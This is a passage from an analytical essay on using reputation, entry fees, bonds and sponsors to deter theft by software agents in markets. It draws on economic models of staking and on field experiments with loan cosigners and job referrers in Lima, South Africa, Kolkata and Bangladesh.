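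One rule that still works despite such mistakes is to treat newcomers badly. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats, which Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues. Suppose 10 per cent of players leave each period. A player that cheats gains 1 today but has a 90 per cent chance of still playing next period, when it would have to start again as a newcomer. If established players always collected dues, it would then lose 1.9 on average: 2 if it met an established player, and 1 if it met another newcomer, whom it could otherwise have exploited. Established players therefore need to collect dues in 1/(0.9 × 1.9), or about 58 per cent, of periods.

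The average payoff under this rule is 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under full cooperation, so the loss is about 5 per cent at 10 per cent turnover and about 14 per cent at 25 per cent turnover. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other equilibrium does substantially better. To deter cheating, an established name must be worth more than a new one by at least the gain from cheating, and transferring value from newcomers to established players creates that difference with the least waste. Limiting newcomers to small transactions is less efficient because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

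Honest newcomers face these dues because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. In one online market for trading cards, newcomers had to send their card first and hope the established trader would send one back.

### Fees, bonds and sponsors

An entry fee makes the dues explicit. If the established players share the fees, an honest player can expect to recover its fee over time, but a player who stays only briefly cannot. If the market's operator keeps the fees, some players are shut out. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which wealthy players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. With 10 per cent turnover, a lifetime of cooperation is worth 10, so a poor player will refuse any fee above 10. To stop a wealthy player from cheating and returning, the fee would have to be at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 111, which is more than poor players will pay.

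In a footnote, they mention a bond as an alternative, which a player would forfeit if a central authority found that it had misbehaved. They see fees as having the advantage of not needing such an authority. But a bond is much cheaper for honest newcomers, because they get it back. Suppose a dishonest cleaner could sell the retailer's customer list for 60 dollars. A new name would have to cost about that much to make stealing the list and starting again unprofitable. An honest cleaner earns only 40 dollars from the job, so a 60-dollar fee would leave it with a loss. If it posted the 60 dollars as a bond instead, and locked-up money cost it 2 per cent a period, it would lose 1.20 dollars a period.

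A newcomer that doesn't have 60 dollars can look for a sponsor to put up the money. This stops whitewashing only if the sponsor can recover its loss from the newcomer's owner, or at least recognise the owner under another name. Otherwise a thief can go from one sponsor to the next and leave each with a loss.

*AgentValve*, a payment protocol, combines a fee with a sponsor. A new provider pays a non-refundable fee and receives the same amount of trust from a "TrustRoot", a party that the design assumes to be honest. The root does not examine newcomers, so its backing gives customers no information about a provider's quality. A provider that pays 10 dollars can have at most 10 dollars of customers' payments at risk through the root at any one time, so if it takes the money and disappears, it only recovers its fee. When a customer is satisfied, the protocol frees that trust for reuse and adds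 direct trust from the customer equal to the payment. After ten satisfied customers have paid 10 dollars each, the provider has 110 dollars of trust for a 10-dollar fee, and a dishonest provider could wait until then to steal. The protocol also limits only the payments that customers can lose, and they may have entrusted the provider with files worth far more.

Another approach is to make names hard to replace. Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that checks each person's real identity and certifies one pseudonym per person in each market. Cryptography keeps the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it certified. In their model, this restores full cooperation, except for mistakes, without charging newcomers. Software agents have no real-world identity to check, so the certificate would have to belong to an agent's principal.

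### Why a good reputation can tempt an agent to steal

*Tempting the Agent* models an agent that builds up a record and can abandon it at any time. The record consists of a reputation level, *F*, which measures how well customers rate the agent, and a maturity, *M*, which measures how much recent evidence supports that rating. Both range from 0 to 1. Together they determine *v*(*F*, *M*), the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent. The paper's numerical examples use the square root of *F* × *M* for *v*. An agent with a reputation level of 0.81 then attracts 45 per cent of the maximum value of business if its maturity is 0.25, and 81 per cent if its maturity is 0.81.

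In each period, the agent either serves its customers for a fee or steals part of the business it is handling. If it serves them, it also chooses how much effort to put in, and more effort improves its future ratings. If it steals, it starts again with a poor reputation.

A better reputation brings an agent more business, which increases both the fees it can expect in future and the amount it can steal now. An agent trusted with 1,000 dollars has twice as much to lose as one trusted with 500 dollars, but it can also steal twice as much. A better reputation makes theft less attractive if the expected fees grow faster than the amount the agent can steal, and more attractive if they grow more slowly. Customers who choose an agent by rating alone may therefore choose the one with the most to gain by stealing from them.

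### The stake needed for one period

A stake reduces what the agent keeps after a theft. The paper first asks how large the stake must be if the agent looks only at the current period. The calculation uses these quantities:

- *v* is the value of the business the agent handles in a period, and *v*(1,1) is its value when both parts of the reputation are at their maximum.
- θ is the fraction of that business the agent can steal.
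- *f* is the agent's fee, as a fraction of the business.
- κS is the stake, also as a fraction of the business.
- κR is the fixed cost of getting back into business after a theft.
- *a* is the cost per period of locking up one dollar, such as the interest it could have earned.

A thief gets θ*v*, loses the stake κS*v*, and pays κR to start again. An honest agent earns *fv* and pays *a*κS*v* to keep the stake locked up. If we leave out the cost of effort, theft brings in no more than honest service when

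(θ − κS)*v* − κR ≤ (*f* − *a*κS)*v*.

Dividing by *v* and collecting the terms in κS gives κS(1 − *a*) ≥ θ − *f* − κR/*v*. The fixed cost κR matters least to the agent with the most business, so a stake that deters this agent deters all the others. The threshold is therefore

κS = [θ − *f* − κR/*v*(1,1)] / (1 − *a*).

Suppose an agent can steal half of its business (θ = 0.5), earns a 5 per cent fee (*f* = 0.05), and pays 2 per cent a period for locked-up money (*a* = 0.02). Let *v*(1,1) = 1 and κR = 0.05. The threshold is (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.05)/0.98, or about 0.41 of the business handled. An agent handling 1,000 dollars would post a bond of about 408 dollars. If it stole 500 dollars, it would lose the bond and pay 50 dollars to start again, leaving it with 42 dollars. If it served honestly, it would earn a 50-dollar fee and pay 8 dollars for the locked-up money, which also leaves 42 dollars.

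Smaller agents need proportionally smaller stakes. An agent with a fifth of the maximum business would need to post about 20 per cent. One with less than about 11 per cent of the maximum would not need a stake, because the fixed cost of starting again would exceed its gain from theft.

This is only a one-period benchmark, as the paper notes. It ignores the future income that a thief gives up, so the threshold is higher than necessary for an agent that cares about the future. It also assumes that a thief always loses its stake and that honest service takes no effort. If careful work cost the agent 0.02 a period, the stake would have to be about 0.43 to make careful work as profitable as theft in that period.

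### What future business adds

In the full model, the agent weights income in the next period by a factor β, between 0 and 1, relative to income today. It compares the value of continuing honestly with the proceeds of one theft plus whatever it can earn after starting again.

*Tempting the Agent* finds a simple solution for reputations that change very slowly. In the limiting case, an honest agent keeps the same volume of business for ever, so its income is worth (*f* − *a*κS)*v*/(1 − β) today. The temptation to steal rises with reputation if

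(θ − κS)(1 − β) > *f* − *a*κS,

and falls with reputation if the inequality is reversed. The table applies the paper's solution to the example above, for an agent with the best possible reputation. It assumes that a new identity attracts 1 per cent of the maximum business, as in the paper's numerical examples.

| Weight on next period's income | Value of honest service, no stake | Value of theft, no stake | Stake needed |
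|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 41% |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 37% |
| 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.46 | none |

With a weight of 0.95, reputation alone keeps the agent honest. With a weight of 0.85 and no stake, an agent remains honest only if it has less than about 28 per cent of the maximum business, because above that level theft is more profitable.

These figures assume that a thief can never rebuild its reputation. If it could regain its old standing by the next period, its future would be the same whether or not it stole, and the required stake would return to 41 per cent for any value of β. Anything that speeds up rebuilding, including fake reviews, therefore makes reputation a weaker deterrent. Fake reviews cost a few cents or less on some agent registries, according to measurements cited by *AgentValve*.

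The incentive to steal also depends on what happens to a thief that keeps its old name. Suppose each new rating counts for a tenth of the reputation level, so a theft that earns the worst possible rating reduces a level of 0.9 to 0.81. With the square-root formula, the agent loses only about 5 per cent of its business. *Tempting the Agent* shows that, for a given value of future reputation, theft is more attractive when part of the old record survives than when the thief has to start over. A registry that averages a proven theft with hundreds of good reviews could therefore deter theft less than one that wipes the record.

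The paper checks these results by solving the full model on a grid of 300 reputation levels and 300 maturities, with θ = 0.7 and *f* = 0.06. For each stake, it measures the share of grid points at which theft is profitable. This share is generally smaller when the stake or the weight on the future is larger, or when a thief has to start again. One set of runs, with slow-changing reputations and a weight of 0.9, used stakes of 0, 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Theft was profitable at some reputations without a stake, but at none with the largest stakes. The one-period formula would have required a stake of about 61 per cent.

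When reputations change faster, the simple solution becomes less accurate, and a better reputation can increase temptation in some places and reduce it in others. The measured share gives every combination of level and maturity equal weight, so it does not predict what proportion of real agents would steal. All the parameters are assumptions, and the paper leaves fitting the model to market data for future work.

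### The cost of locked-up money

An honest agent bears the cost of locking up a stake in every period, while a thief loses the stake only once. If locked-up money costs 2 per cent a period and β is 0.95, the present value of the cost of keeping one dollar locked up for ever is 0.02/(1 − 0.95), or 40 cents. A thief would lose the whole dollar, so a larger stake favours honesty. At 7.5 per cent, the cost is 1.50 dollars, and a larger stake can make theft relatively more attractive to agents with a lot of business.

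Even so, *Tempting the Agent* shows that in the slow-reputation limit a larger stake never leads an honest agent to steal. The result depends on the assumptions that the stake is smaller than the amount an agent can steal and that *a* is smaller than *f*. Together, these assumptions ensure that the fee always exceeds the cost of the stake. If the stake cost more than the fee, honest agents would lose money on every job, and a larger stake might encourage theft. The paper calls this case over-staking and leaves it for future research.

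Imperfect detection could easily lead to over-staking. The paper does not calculate this, but we can extend its one-period formula by supposing that a thief loses its stake only with probability *d*. In the example, the required stake becomes 0.40/(*d* − 0.02). If *d* is 0.4, the agent must post about 105 per cent of the business it handles. If *d* is 0.1, it must post five times the business, which costs 10 per cent of that business each period, twice its fee. Honest service and theft would then both lose money, so nobody would join. With these numbers, a stake can deter theft and leave honest work profitable only if the chance of detection is above 18 per cent.

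A bond also costs more the longer it has to stay in place. At 2 per cent a period, a 25-dollar bond costs the sponsor 50 cents a period. If a stolen customer list typically takes ten periods to surface, the bond has to stay in place that long and costs 5 dollars, half of a 10-dollar endorsement fee.

In the paper's model, a larger stake also lowers the quality of honest work, because an agent that never steals makes less effort as its stake rises. The cost of the stake makes additional business less profitable, so the agent gains less from a better reputation. The paper therefore recommends the smallest stake that still prevents theft. It also suggests paying interest on stakes, or letting agents stake illiquid tokens that have few other uses. Such tokens would cost the agent little to lock up, but a victim compensated with them might struggle to sell them.

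### When honest sponsors lose their bonds

Honest sponsors sometimes lose their stakes, although the staking formula assumes that only thieves do. In Friedman and Resnick's model, the players have to punish even accidental cheating, because otherwise deliberate cheats would claim that theirs was an accident. Bar-Zur and Eyal (2025), in *Elastic Restaking Networks*, consider services that confiscate stakes unjustly because of software bugs or malice.

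None of these papers works out how such errors limit a sponsor's stake, but the earlier condition *dL* ≥ *b* can be extended to cover them. Suppose a sponsor receives *b* = 10 dollars for every endorsement, whether the endorsee is good or bad. An adjudicator takes its stake *L* with probability *d* = 0.4 after a false endorsement and with probability *e* = 0.05 after an honest one. Lying doesn't pay if *L* is at least *b*/*d*, or 25 dollars. Honest endorsement is worthwhile only if *L* is at most *b*/*e*, or 200 dollars. A workable stake therefore lies between

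*b*/*d* ≤ *L* ≤ *b*/*e*.

If the error rate rises to 0.2, the upper limit falls to 50 dollars. At 0.4 there is no workable range, because one exists only if *d* is greater than *e*.

A bribe on top of the ordinary fee narrows the range of workable stakes. If a bad cleaner bribes the sponsor with 10 dollars, the sponsor earns 20 dollars by lying, and the smallest workable stake rises to 50 dollars. When the bribe equals the fee, a stake can work only if the adjudicator is at least twice as likely to punish a false endorsement as an honest one. The earlier figure of 28.6 dollars was lower because it was based on a fee that only just covered an honest sponsor's losses.

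A relying party that isn't sure how often lies are detected might ask for a stake of 100 dollars, the amount needed when *d* is only 0.1. An honest sponsor would then lose 5 dollars per endorsement on average. That average understates the risk to a small sponsor, which has about a 64 per cent chance of losing its stake at least once over 20 honest endorsements.

The error rate also depends on who receives a confiscated bond. If it goes to the relying party, that party has a reason to report failures that never happened. The owner of a cleaner could hire it through a second agent, make it fail on purpose, and collect the sponsor's bond. Destroying the bond would remove this incentive but leave real victims without compensation.

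*AgentValve* has a similar problem, because a malicious buyer can give an honest provider a bad rating, which destroys some of the trust that other honest agents rely on. The protocol makes this expensive by letting buyers route payments through honest agents only to the extent that they have already paid honest providers and rated them well. Giving a bad rating also uses up that access. If a payment can pass through at most four links, attackers can destroy no more than 3 dollars of trust between honest agents for each dollar they have paid to honest agents.

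### One bond behind many endorsements

A sponsor can overuse a bond, just as Una could overuse her friendship with Tom. Suppose a sponsor uses one 25-dollar bond to back ten false endorsements at once, each worth 10 dollars to it. It collects 100 dollars and can lose at most 25, so it makes at least 75 dollars even if the adjudicator catches every lie. Each relying party sees a bond that would be large enough if the sponsor had made no other promises.

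Ten separate bonds would require 250 dollars. A shared bond could be smaller if the adjudicator took all of it after the first proven lie. If each lie is discovered independently, the chance of catching at least one of the ten is 99.4 per cent, so about 101 dollars would be enough. But an honest sponsor would then have a 40 per cent chance of losing the entire bond through an error in any one of the ten endorsements. And if all ten endorsees ran the same software, their faults might be discovered all together or not at all. In that case, the chance of catching the sponsor would stay at 0.4, and the shared bond would again have to be 250 dollars.

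Blockchain services already have this problem on a large scale. Their operators, called validators, post stakes that they lose if they misbehave, and restaking networks let them pledge the same stake to several services. Bar-Zur and Eyal put the amount in these networks at over 20 billion dollars. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024), in *Robust Restaking Networks*, give an example in which three validators corrupt four services, earn 4 units and lose only 3 units of stake. *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) points out that sharing validators with a large service can raise the stake a small one needs. If corrupting the small service is worth 1 and corrupting the large one is worth 1,000, the small service may need about 1,000 times as much stake as it would on its own. Similarly, a retailer with an 80-dollar file would be unwise to rely on a sponsor whose bond also backs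 an agent handling 80,000 dollars.

Losses can also spread, because each confiscation leaves less money to secure everything else the bond supports. Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that a safety margin limits the damage. If the stake that attackers would lose always exceeds their profit by at least a fraction γ, a sudden loss of a fraction ψ of all stakes can cause a total loss of at most (1 + 1/γ)ψ. An initial loss of 0.1 per cent can therefore grow to at most 1.1 per cent with a 10 per cent margin, or 10.1 per cent with a 1 per cent margin.

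Dividing the bond among endorsements would prevent both kinds of failure. EigenLayer, the best-known restaking network, has proposed a revision in which validators divide their stake among services without exceeding the total. Bar-Zur and Eyal argue that some sharing is still useful. In their design, a validator can make pledges that add up to more than its stake, and after a loss the remaining money backs its other pledges. In many of their examples, an intermediate amount of sharing protects best against a combination of coordinated attacks and wrongful confiscation.

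Their model doesn't transfer directly to sponsors. An attack on a blockchain service usually requires validators with a large share of its stake to cooperate, whereas a sponsor can make a false endorsement alone. They also prove that finding a profitable attack in a general network is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. A purchasing agent may therefore be unable to tell whether a heavily shared bond is safe, even with a complete list of what the bond backs.

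*AgentValve* avoids the problem for payments by reserving trust when a payment begins and releasing it only after the customer gives feedback or a deadline passes. Until then, no other payment can rely on the same trust. A registry of endorsements could reserve bonds in the same way. It would also need to prevent sponsors from pledging the same money in other registries, for example by holding the money.

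### When the sponsor and the endorsee have the same owner

An owner that controls both the sponsor and the cleaner needs no bribe, so it keeps the full proceeds if the cleaner steals a customer list worth 60 dollars. At a detection probability of 0.4, the sponsor's bond must be at least 60/0.4, or 150 dollars, to make the theft unprofitable. A 25-dollar bond based on an expected 10-dollar bribe would be far too small. This again extends *dL* ≥ *b*, by replacing the bribe with the proceeds of the theft.

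A large enough bond still deters theft, because the owner who would profit from the theft would also lose the bond. A relying party that cannot establish who owns a sponsor should therefore base the required bond on the most the cleaner could steal.

The same owner could create ten sponsors. If each sponsor posted a separate 25-dollar bond and the adjudicator confiscated all ten after a proven theft, the owner would lose 250 dollars. At a detection probability of 0.4, the expected loss would be 100 dollars, enough to deter the 60-dollar theft. If all ten sponsors had pledged one shared 25-dollar bond, the expected loss would be only 10 dollars.

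## Field experiments with human guarantors and referrers

A sponsor with something to lose may choose more carefully whom to back, which economists call selection, or may watch, help and press that person afterwards, which they call enforcement. Good results alone don't show which happened, since a borrower may repay because they are reliable or because their sponsor helped or pressed them. Economists have separated the two by changing the sponsor's stake without warning after the sponsor has chosen whom to back, so any effect of the change must come from enforcement.

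### Cosigners in two Lima shantytowns

After surveying informal lending in two communities in Lima, Karlan and colleagues ran a loan programme in both. The programme had sponsors in each community, and anyone else who wanted a loan had to persuade one of them to cosign it. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, counts 282 households with 26 sponsors in one community and 371 households with 25 sponsors in the other. *Experiments on Trust and Risk-Sharing in Real-World Social Networks* (Rosenblat, 2011) reports the results.

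If a borrower defaulted, the sponsor had to repay the loan, according to J-PAL's *Valuing Trust in Shantytowns in Peru*. *Measuring Trust in Peruvian Shantytowns* (Karlan, Mobius and colleagues, 2015) adds that both were reported to the credit bureau. A sponsor therefore staked money, a credit record and sometimes a friendship. The programme also entered sponsors in lotteries, with more points for backing more loans, which gave them some reason to be less selective about whom they backed.

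Each household received a card that listed the sponsors in its community, with a monthly interest rate beside each name. The rate was highest for direct friends and fell with social distance, at a steepness chosen at random. On the flattest schedule, a typical household would pay 4.5 per cent a month if a direct friend cosigned and 4.375 per cent if a friend of a friend did. On the steepest, the rate with a friend of a friend was 3.75 per cent.

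The programme made 128 six-month loans, averaging 1,228 soles (about 380 dollars). Direct friends cosigned 53 per cent of them and friends of friends another 26 per cent. Borrowers responded to price. If a direct friend counts as distance 1 and a friend of a friend as distance 2, the average distance to the cosigner rose from 1.3 on the flattest price schedule to 1.9 on the steepest. People were also more likely to cosign for someone who had lent them money before.

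Rosenblat estimates that having a direct friend as cosigner, rather than a friend of a friend, was worth 2.9 percentage points of monthly interest, or about 17 per cent of the loan over six months. The largest discount that any card offered for moving from a friend to a friend of a friend was 0.75 points, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond what borrowers were offered. Borrowers also repaid part of the capital every month, so if they owed interest only on the remainder, that value would be nearer 10 per cent of the loan.

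To test enforcement, the programme chose half of the sponsors at random after the loans had begun and wrote to them and their borrowers that the sponsor was now liable for only half of the loan. Keeping the sponsor fully liable raised repayment by about 20 per cent when the sponsor was a direct friend of the borrower, but made no difference when the sponsor was a more distant acquaintance. Among direct friends, full liability similarly had more effect when the sponsor and borrower spent more than two hours a week together.

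When cosigners stayed fully liable, loans backed by friends and non-friends had similar repayment rates, even though non-friends had less influence over the borrower. Rosenblat explains this by whom each group agreed to back. A friend could accept a risky borrower because she could make him pay. Someone without that influence would back only a borrower she expected to pay anyway, so halving her liability later did not affect repayment.

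The explanation fits the pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper describes itself as preliminary and gives no standard errors for the effect of release. About 68 of the 128 loans had a friend as cosigner, so each group had roughly 34 loans with friends and 30 with non-friends. With so few loans, a moderate effect among non-friends could easily go undetected. Borrowers also chose their own cosigners, so those who chose friends may have differed from the others in many ways. The results show how much of each loan was repaid but not who repaid it, so some of the extra repayment may have come from the cosigners.

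### A 12-dollar bonus in South Africa

Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015), in *Referrals*, used a similar surprise to separate selection from enforcement more cleanly. They worked with Opportunity Finance South Africa, a lender in KwaZulu-Natal whose loans averaged about 3,500 rand, or 400 dollars. Between February 2008 and July 2009, the lender gave 4,408 of its approved borrowers a card to pass to one friend, who received 40 rand if approved for a loan. The referrer had no liability for the friend's debt, and staked only the chance to earn a bonus of 100 rand, or about 12 dollars.

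A random draw decided which half of the referrers would receive the bonus if the lender approved their friend's loan, and which half would receive it only if the friend repaid on time. The second group had a reason to choose a reliable friend. After approving a loan, the lender telephoned the referrer, and in half the cases it improved the bonus terms. Some referrers who were waiting for repayment got their 100 rand at once, so they no longer had a reason to press their friend to repay. Some who had already earned the bonus were offered another 100 rand if the friend repaid, which gave them a reason to press the friend, but only after they had chosen whom to refer.

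Friends brought in 430 cards, and the lender approved 245 loans. The table shows the share of loans that the lender later wrote off as unrecoverable.

| Promise before the referrer chose a friend | No reward for repayment after the call | Reward for repayment after the call |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus if the lender approves the loan | 15.5% | 4.7% |
| Bonus if the friend repays | 18.8% | 9.2% |

The difference from left to right within each row shows the effect of enforcement, because the referrers in that row had the same incentive when they chose. With the two rows combined, a reward for repayment cut write-offs by 10.2 percentage points (standard error 4.2) and the share of borrowers charged penalty interest for late payment by about 19 points.

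Comparing the rows within a column shows the effect of selection. Referrers who expected to be paid for repayment chose friends whose loans were written off slightly more often, not less, by 4 percentage points (standard error 4.1). The difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent range runs from about 4 points fewer write-offs to 12 points more, so a useful selection effect is still possible.

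The referrers do seem to have tried to choose well. Compared with the other group, those with a bonus for repayment had about 1.5 times the odds of referring a colleague rather than a relative, and about 2.8 times the odds of referring someone from church. But Opportunity already used credit-bureau scores and accepted only people with a documented salary, so the referrers may have had little to add. It approved 55 per cent of referred applicants and only 23 per cent of walk-in applicants. That gap could mean that referrers knew who was creditworthy, or only that people with good credit tend to have friends with good credit.

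Bryan and colleagues doubt that the 12-dollar payment worked simply because referrers shared it with borrowers, since even their smaller estimates imply a fall in default of about 500 rand on an average loan. They compare the result with an earlier experiment at another South African lender, which rewarded borrowers directly. There, cutting the interest rate on a borrower's next loan by 3.85 percentage points raised on-time repayment by only about 2.5 points. By their rough calculation, a direct reward would have to make the next loan almost interest-free to have the same effect as a small payment to a friend.

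Another explanation is that the telephone call changed what people thought of the lender. Referrers who received their bonus early may have concluded that the lender did not care about repayment, and their friends' loans had the highest rate of write-offs. But enforcement also reduced write-offs, from 15.5 to 4.7 per cent, in the row where nobody received that message. The referrers' own repayment also showed no sign of such an effect.

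Bryan and colleagues count monitoring, social pressure, informal insurance and direct help as enforcement, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. They do not claim that the scheme made people better off, since heavy pressure may harm a borrower more than it benefits the lender.

### Choosing a worker in Kolkata

Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, studied only the choice of whom to refer, without enforcement. In 2009 they recruited 561 men from households in Kolkata, India, for a temporary job arranging coloured swatches into patterns according to logical rules. The job paid 135 rupees (about 3 dollars), more than a typical day's income in the area. Afterwards, they asked each man to return with a male friend or relative who would be good at the task, and offered the referrer one of five payments at random. Three were fixed fees of 60, 80 or 110 rupees.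 The other two started at 60 rupees and added a bonus of up to 20 or up to 50 rupees, depending on the referred man's performance.

When the pair arrived, the researchers told them that the referrer would receive the full bonus whatever happened. The referrer therefore had no reason to coach, pressure or pay the recruit, so any difference in performance would reflect whom the referrer had chosen.

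Beaman and Magruder describe the choice with a short model. A referrer may prefer to bring in a less able friend, perhaps because the friend owes him money or will return the favour. Let *s* be the extra private benefit from doing so, *P* the bonus for an able recruit, and β the chance that the referrer judges a friend's ability correctly. The friend who looks able earns him the bonus with probability β, and the friend who looks less able earns it with probability 1 − β. He should therefore choose the one who looks able if

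*P* > *s*/(2β − 1).

If the private benefit is 20 rupees and the referrer is right 90 per cent of the time, a bonus above 25 rupees is enough to change his choice. If he is right only 60 per cent of the time, the bonus must exceed 100 rupees. If he is guessing, no bonus will work. The required stake therefore rises with the sponsor's private benefit, and rises steeply as the sponsor's knowledge gets worse.

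About 72 per cent of the men returned with someone. The larger bonus made them about 8 percentage points more likely to bring a colleague, and 7 points less likely to bring a relative, than men on fixed fees. These are large shifts, since only about one in seven or eight of the men on fixed fees brought a colleague, and a similar share brought a relative.

On average, however, the new recruits were no better at the puzzles. The larger bonus brought in better recruits only when the referrer had done well himself. For each standard deviation increase in the referrer's own score, the bonus raised his recruit's score by a further 0.37 standard deviations (standard error 0.16). A referrer one standard deviation above average brought in someone who scored about 0.29 standard deviations higher than the person he would have recruited for a fixed fee.

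The weaker referrers seem to have tried too, since they also replaced relatives with colleagues, but they couldn't tell who would do well. The researchers asked each man how many of the four puzzles his recruit would solve. Among referrers with above-average scores, recruits expected to solve all four scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than those expected to solve none. Among the other referrers, the predictions had no detectable relation to the results. Beaman and Magruder cannot rule out that the weaker referrers also had fewer able friends to choose from.

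The larger bonus also made men with better scores more likely to bring anyone at all, by about 16 percentage points per standard deviation of score, while fixed fees had no such effect. A stake can therefore improve a pool of endorsements by attracting sponsors who are good judges and discouraging those who are not.

The good judges knew things about their friends that a CV would not show. The estimate of 0.37 hardly changed when Beaman and Magruder accounted for the recruits' age, education, occupation, income and scores on two standard cognitive tests. A plausible reason for the difference from South Africa is that the lender there had already screened applicants with credit data, while the employer in Kolkata knew nothing about the recruits until they arrived. In both experiments, a stake made referrers pass over their relatives.

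The Kolkata job lasted a couple of hours, and the referrers had no ongoing job with the employer to protect. An employee who refers a friend for a permanent post has more reputation at risk, but also a stronger wish to help the friend. As in South Africa, the referrers could miss a bonus, and some people may react differently to losing money they already have.

### Garment workers who answer for their relatives

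In many markets, the person seeking trust has nothing to forfeit. Heath (2011), in *Why do Firms Hire using Referrals?*, argues that garment factories in Bangladesh get round this problem by holding the referrer responsible. The factories could judge a garment's quality only by inspecting it by hand, so they could not fully observe how carefully people worked. They also couldn't punish a careless beginner much, because her pay was already near the legal minimum, then about $22 a month. They couldn't rely on the promise of a long career either, since the typical worker had only 38 months' experience in the industry and people often moved between factories.

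A factory can cut a referrer's pay if she earns more than the minimum wage. Suppose a beginner will work carefully only if she stands to lose 5 dollars. The factory can take the 5 dollars from the aunt who recommended her, and the aunt can recover it from her niece at home. The beginner then has the same reason to be careful as if the factory had fined her directly. The aunt's position is close to that of Hambros between the Amsterdam bank and the shipowner, except that the relationship is family rather than business.

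Heath tested the idea with a 2009 survey of 972 garment workers in villages outside Dhaka. About a third had a referral for their current job, and 45 per cent of the referrals came from someone in the same extended-family compound. In these cases she could compare the wages of the worker and the referrer over time.

Relatives' wages may rise and fall together for reasons such as similar ability and training. Heath therefore compared referral pairs with other pairs of relatives from the same compound, both when the two people worked in the same factory and when they did not. Sharing a factory strengthened the link between wages more for referral pairs than for other relatives. When one person's wage rose by 10 per cent, the extra rise in the other's wage associated with sharing a factory was about 1.7 percentage points larger for referral pairs. The estimate stayed large after she allowed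 for changes in pay for particular machines or positions, but it then fell just short of statistical significance.

The skills of referred workers and their referrers also fit Heath's account. Referred workers had 0.67 fewer years of schooling and 0.59 fewer years of experience than others in the same factory, while referrers had slightly more of both. The factories were apparently using well-paid referrers to secure the conduct of people they might otherwise have turned away. Heath finds no sign, in who left or in how wages changed, that factories had more left to learn about workers hired without a referral. They should have had more to learn about those workers if referrals mainly revealed hidden talent.

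This study is observational. Nobody assigned referrals or penalties at random, and the workers reported their past wages from memory. Heath infers the penalty from the pattern of wages, and she knew of no factory with a formal policy on referrals. The survey also counted people as referrers if they had only passed on news of a vacancy, but including them would tend to weaken the pattern rather than create it. The figures come from a draft, but the published version, Heath (2018), *Why Do Firms Hire Using Referrals?*, reaches the same conclusion about moral hazard.

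### Paying more for a referral

A larger referral bonus raises the sponsor's gain *b* in the earlier condition *dL* ≥ *b*, but it doesn't raise the loss *L* unless the employer withholds the bonus when the recruit turns out badly. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) studied referral programmes that a grocery chain introduced in randomly chosen stores. They found that larger bonuses brought in more referrals but lowered their quality.

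That would be expected if people started to recommend acquaintances whom they would not have recommended for less. The comparison is between larger and smaller bonuses, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having nothing at risk. In Kolkata, by contrast, raising the fixed fee from 60 to 110 rupees had no clear effect on the recruits' scores, though these groups were small and each man could bring only one person.

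The grocery chain's referral programmes still reduced staff turnover by 15 per cent. Referred workers stayed longer than others, but most of the reduction came from workers without a referral, who also stayed longer in stores that had a programme. Friebel and colleagues find most support for the explanation that employees like being involved in hiring. An employer that looked only at turnover could therefore conclude that the referrals were good, even though much of the improvement had another cause.

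Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment*, ran three field experiments on referrals in an online labour market. Referred workers performed better and were more likely to persist than their visible characteristics would predict. They did especially well when they worked directly with the person who had referred them. But Pallais and Sands found no evidence that they worked harder out of concern for that relationship or for the referrer's standing with the firm. This is roughly the reverse of the South African result, where pressure from friends mattered but their choice of whom to refer did not. In South Africa, however, referrers had a financial stake in the outcome, which gave them a direct reason to apply pressure. The comparison suggests that a personal connection doesn't automatically lead to enforcement.

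### Selection and enforcement among software agents

In the data-cleaning case, a sponsor that met the cleaner last week is like a distant cosigner in Lima. A larger stake might make this sponsor choose more carefully whom to endorse without changing what happens after the job starts.

The cleaner's developer, or the firm that deploys it, has more control over it than any friend has over a borrower. It can inspect the cleaner's logs, limit its access to the customer list, rerun the records it skipped, or stop it halfway and replace it with another version. Enforcement could therefore work for software too, without relying on affection or shame, where the sponsor has technical control of the endorsee. This is an inference from experiments with people, and it assumes that whoever controls the software cares about the loss.

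If the inference is right, how long the stake lasts matters. In Lima and South Africa, repayment was worse when the lender reduced the sponsor's stake while the loan was running. A developer whose guarantee ends when the cleaner delivers the file has little reason to check what happens to the customer list afterwards. The retailer would do better with a guarantee that lasts as long as the cleaner can cause harm.

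Control may also lead sponsors to accept weaker endorsees, as friends seem to have done in Lima. A developer that expects its monitoring to catch errors could reasonably vouch for a cleaner that makes frequent mistakes. The retailer would be safe while the monitoring continued, but not if it copied the cleaner to its own servers, where the developer could no longer monitor it. The endorsement should therefore state which controls it depends on.

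When a stake rewards control, sponsors may also favor endorsees they can easily control. Bryan and colleagues considered whether referrers would pick people they could easily pressure. They found no clear evidence of this, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. A software sponsor can most easily control its own agents, so it might endorse only those if it faced a large penalty. The retailer would then get enforcement without an independent assessment of the agent.

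To help with selection, the sponsor needs to know something that the relying party does not. A sponsor can test software more thoroughly than a referrer in Kolkata could test a friend. It can give the cleaner a file with planted duplicates, count how many remain, and repeat the test hundreds of times with little effort. But if the retailer can run the same test, or read the same scores in a public registry, the endorsement may add as little as the referrals did in South Africa. Records of earlier private jobs would be more useful.

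The weaker referrers in Kolkata suggest that not every sponsor with money at stake can judge the work. But some software tasks may be easier to check than to perform. For example, a sponsor that cannot merge customer records may still be able to count duplicates.

A sponsor's knowledge of a software agent can also go out of date quickly. A man who was good at puzzles when he was referred was still good at them when he came to the study site a few days later, but an agent's operator can change its underlying model or instructions after the sponsor has tested it, without changing its name. An endorsement based on selection would have to refer to a particular version and lapse when that version changed. A sponsor with continuing control could instead retest the agent after each change, or withdraw it.

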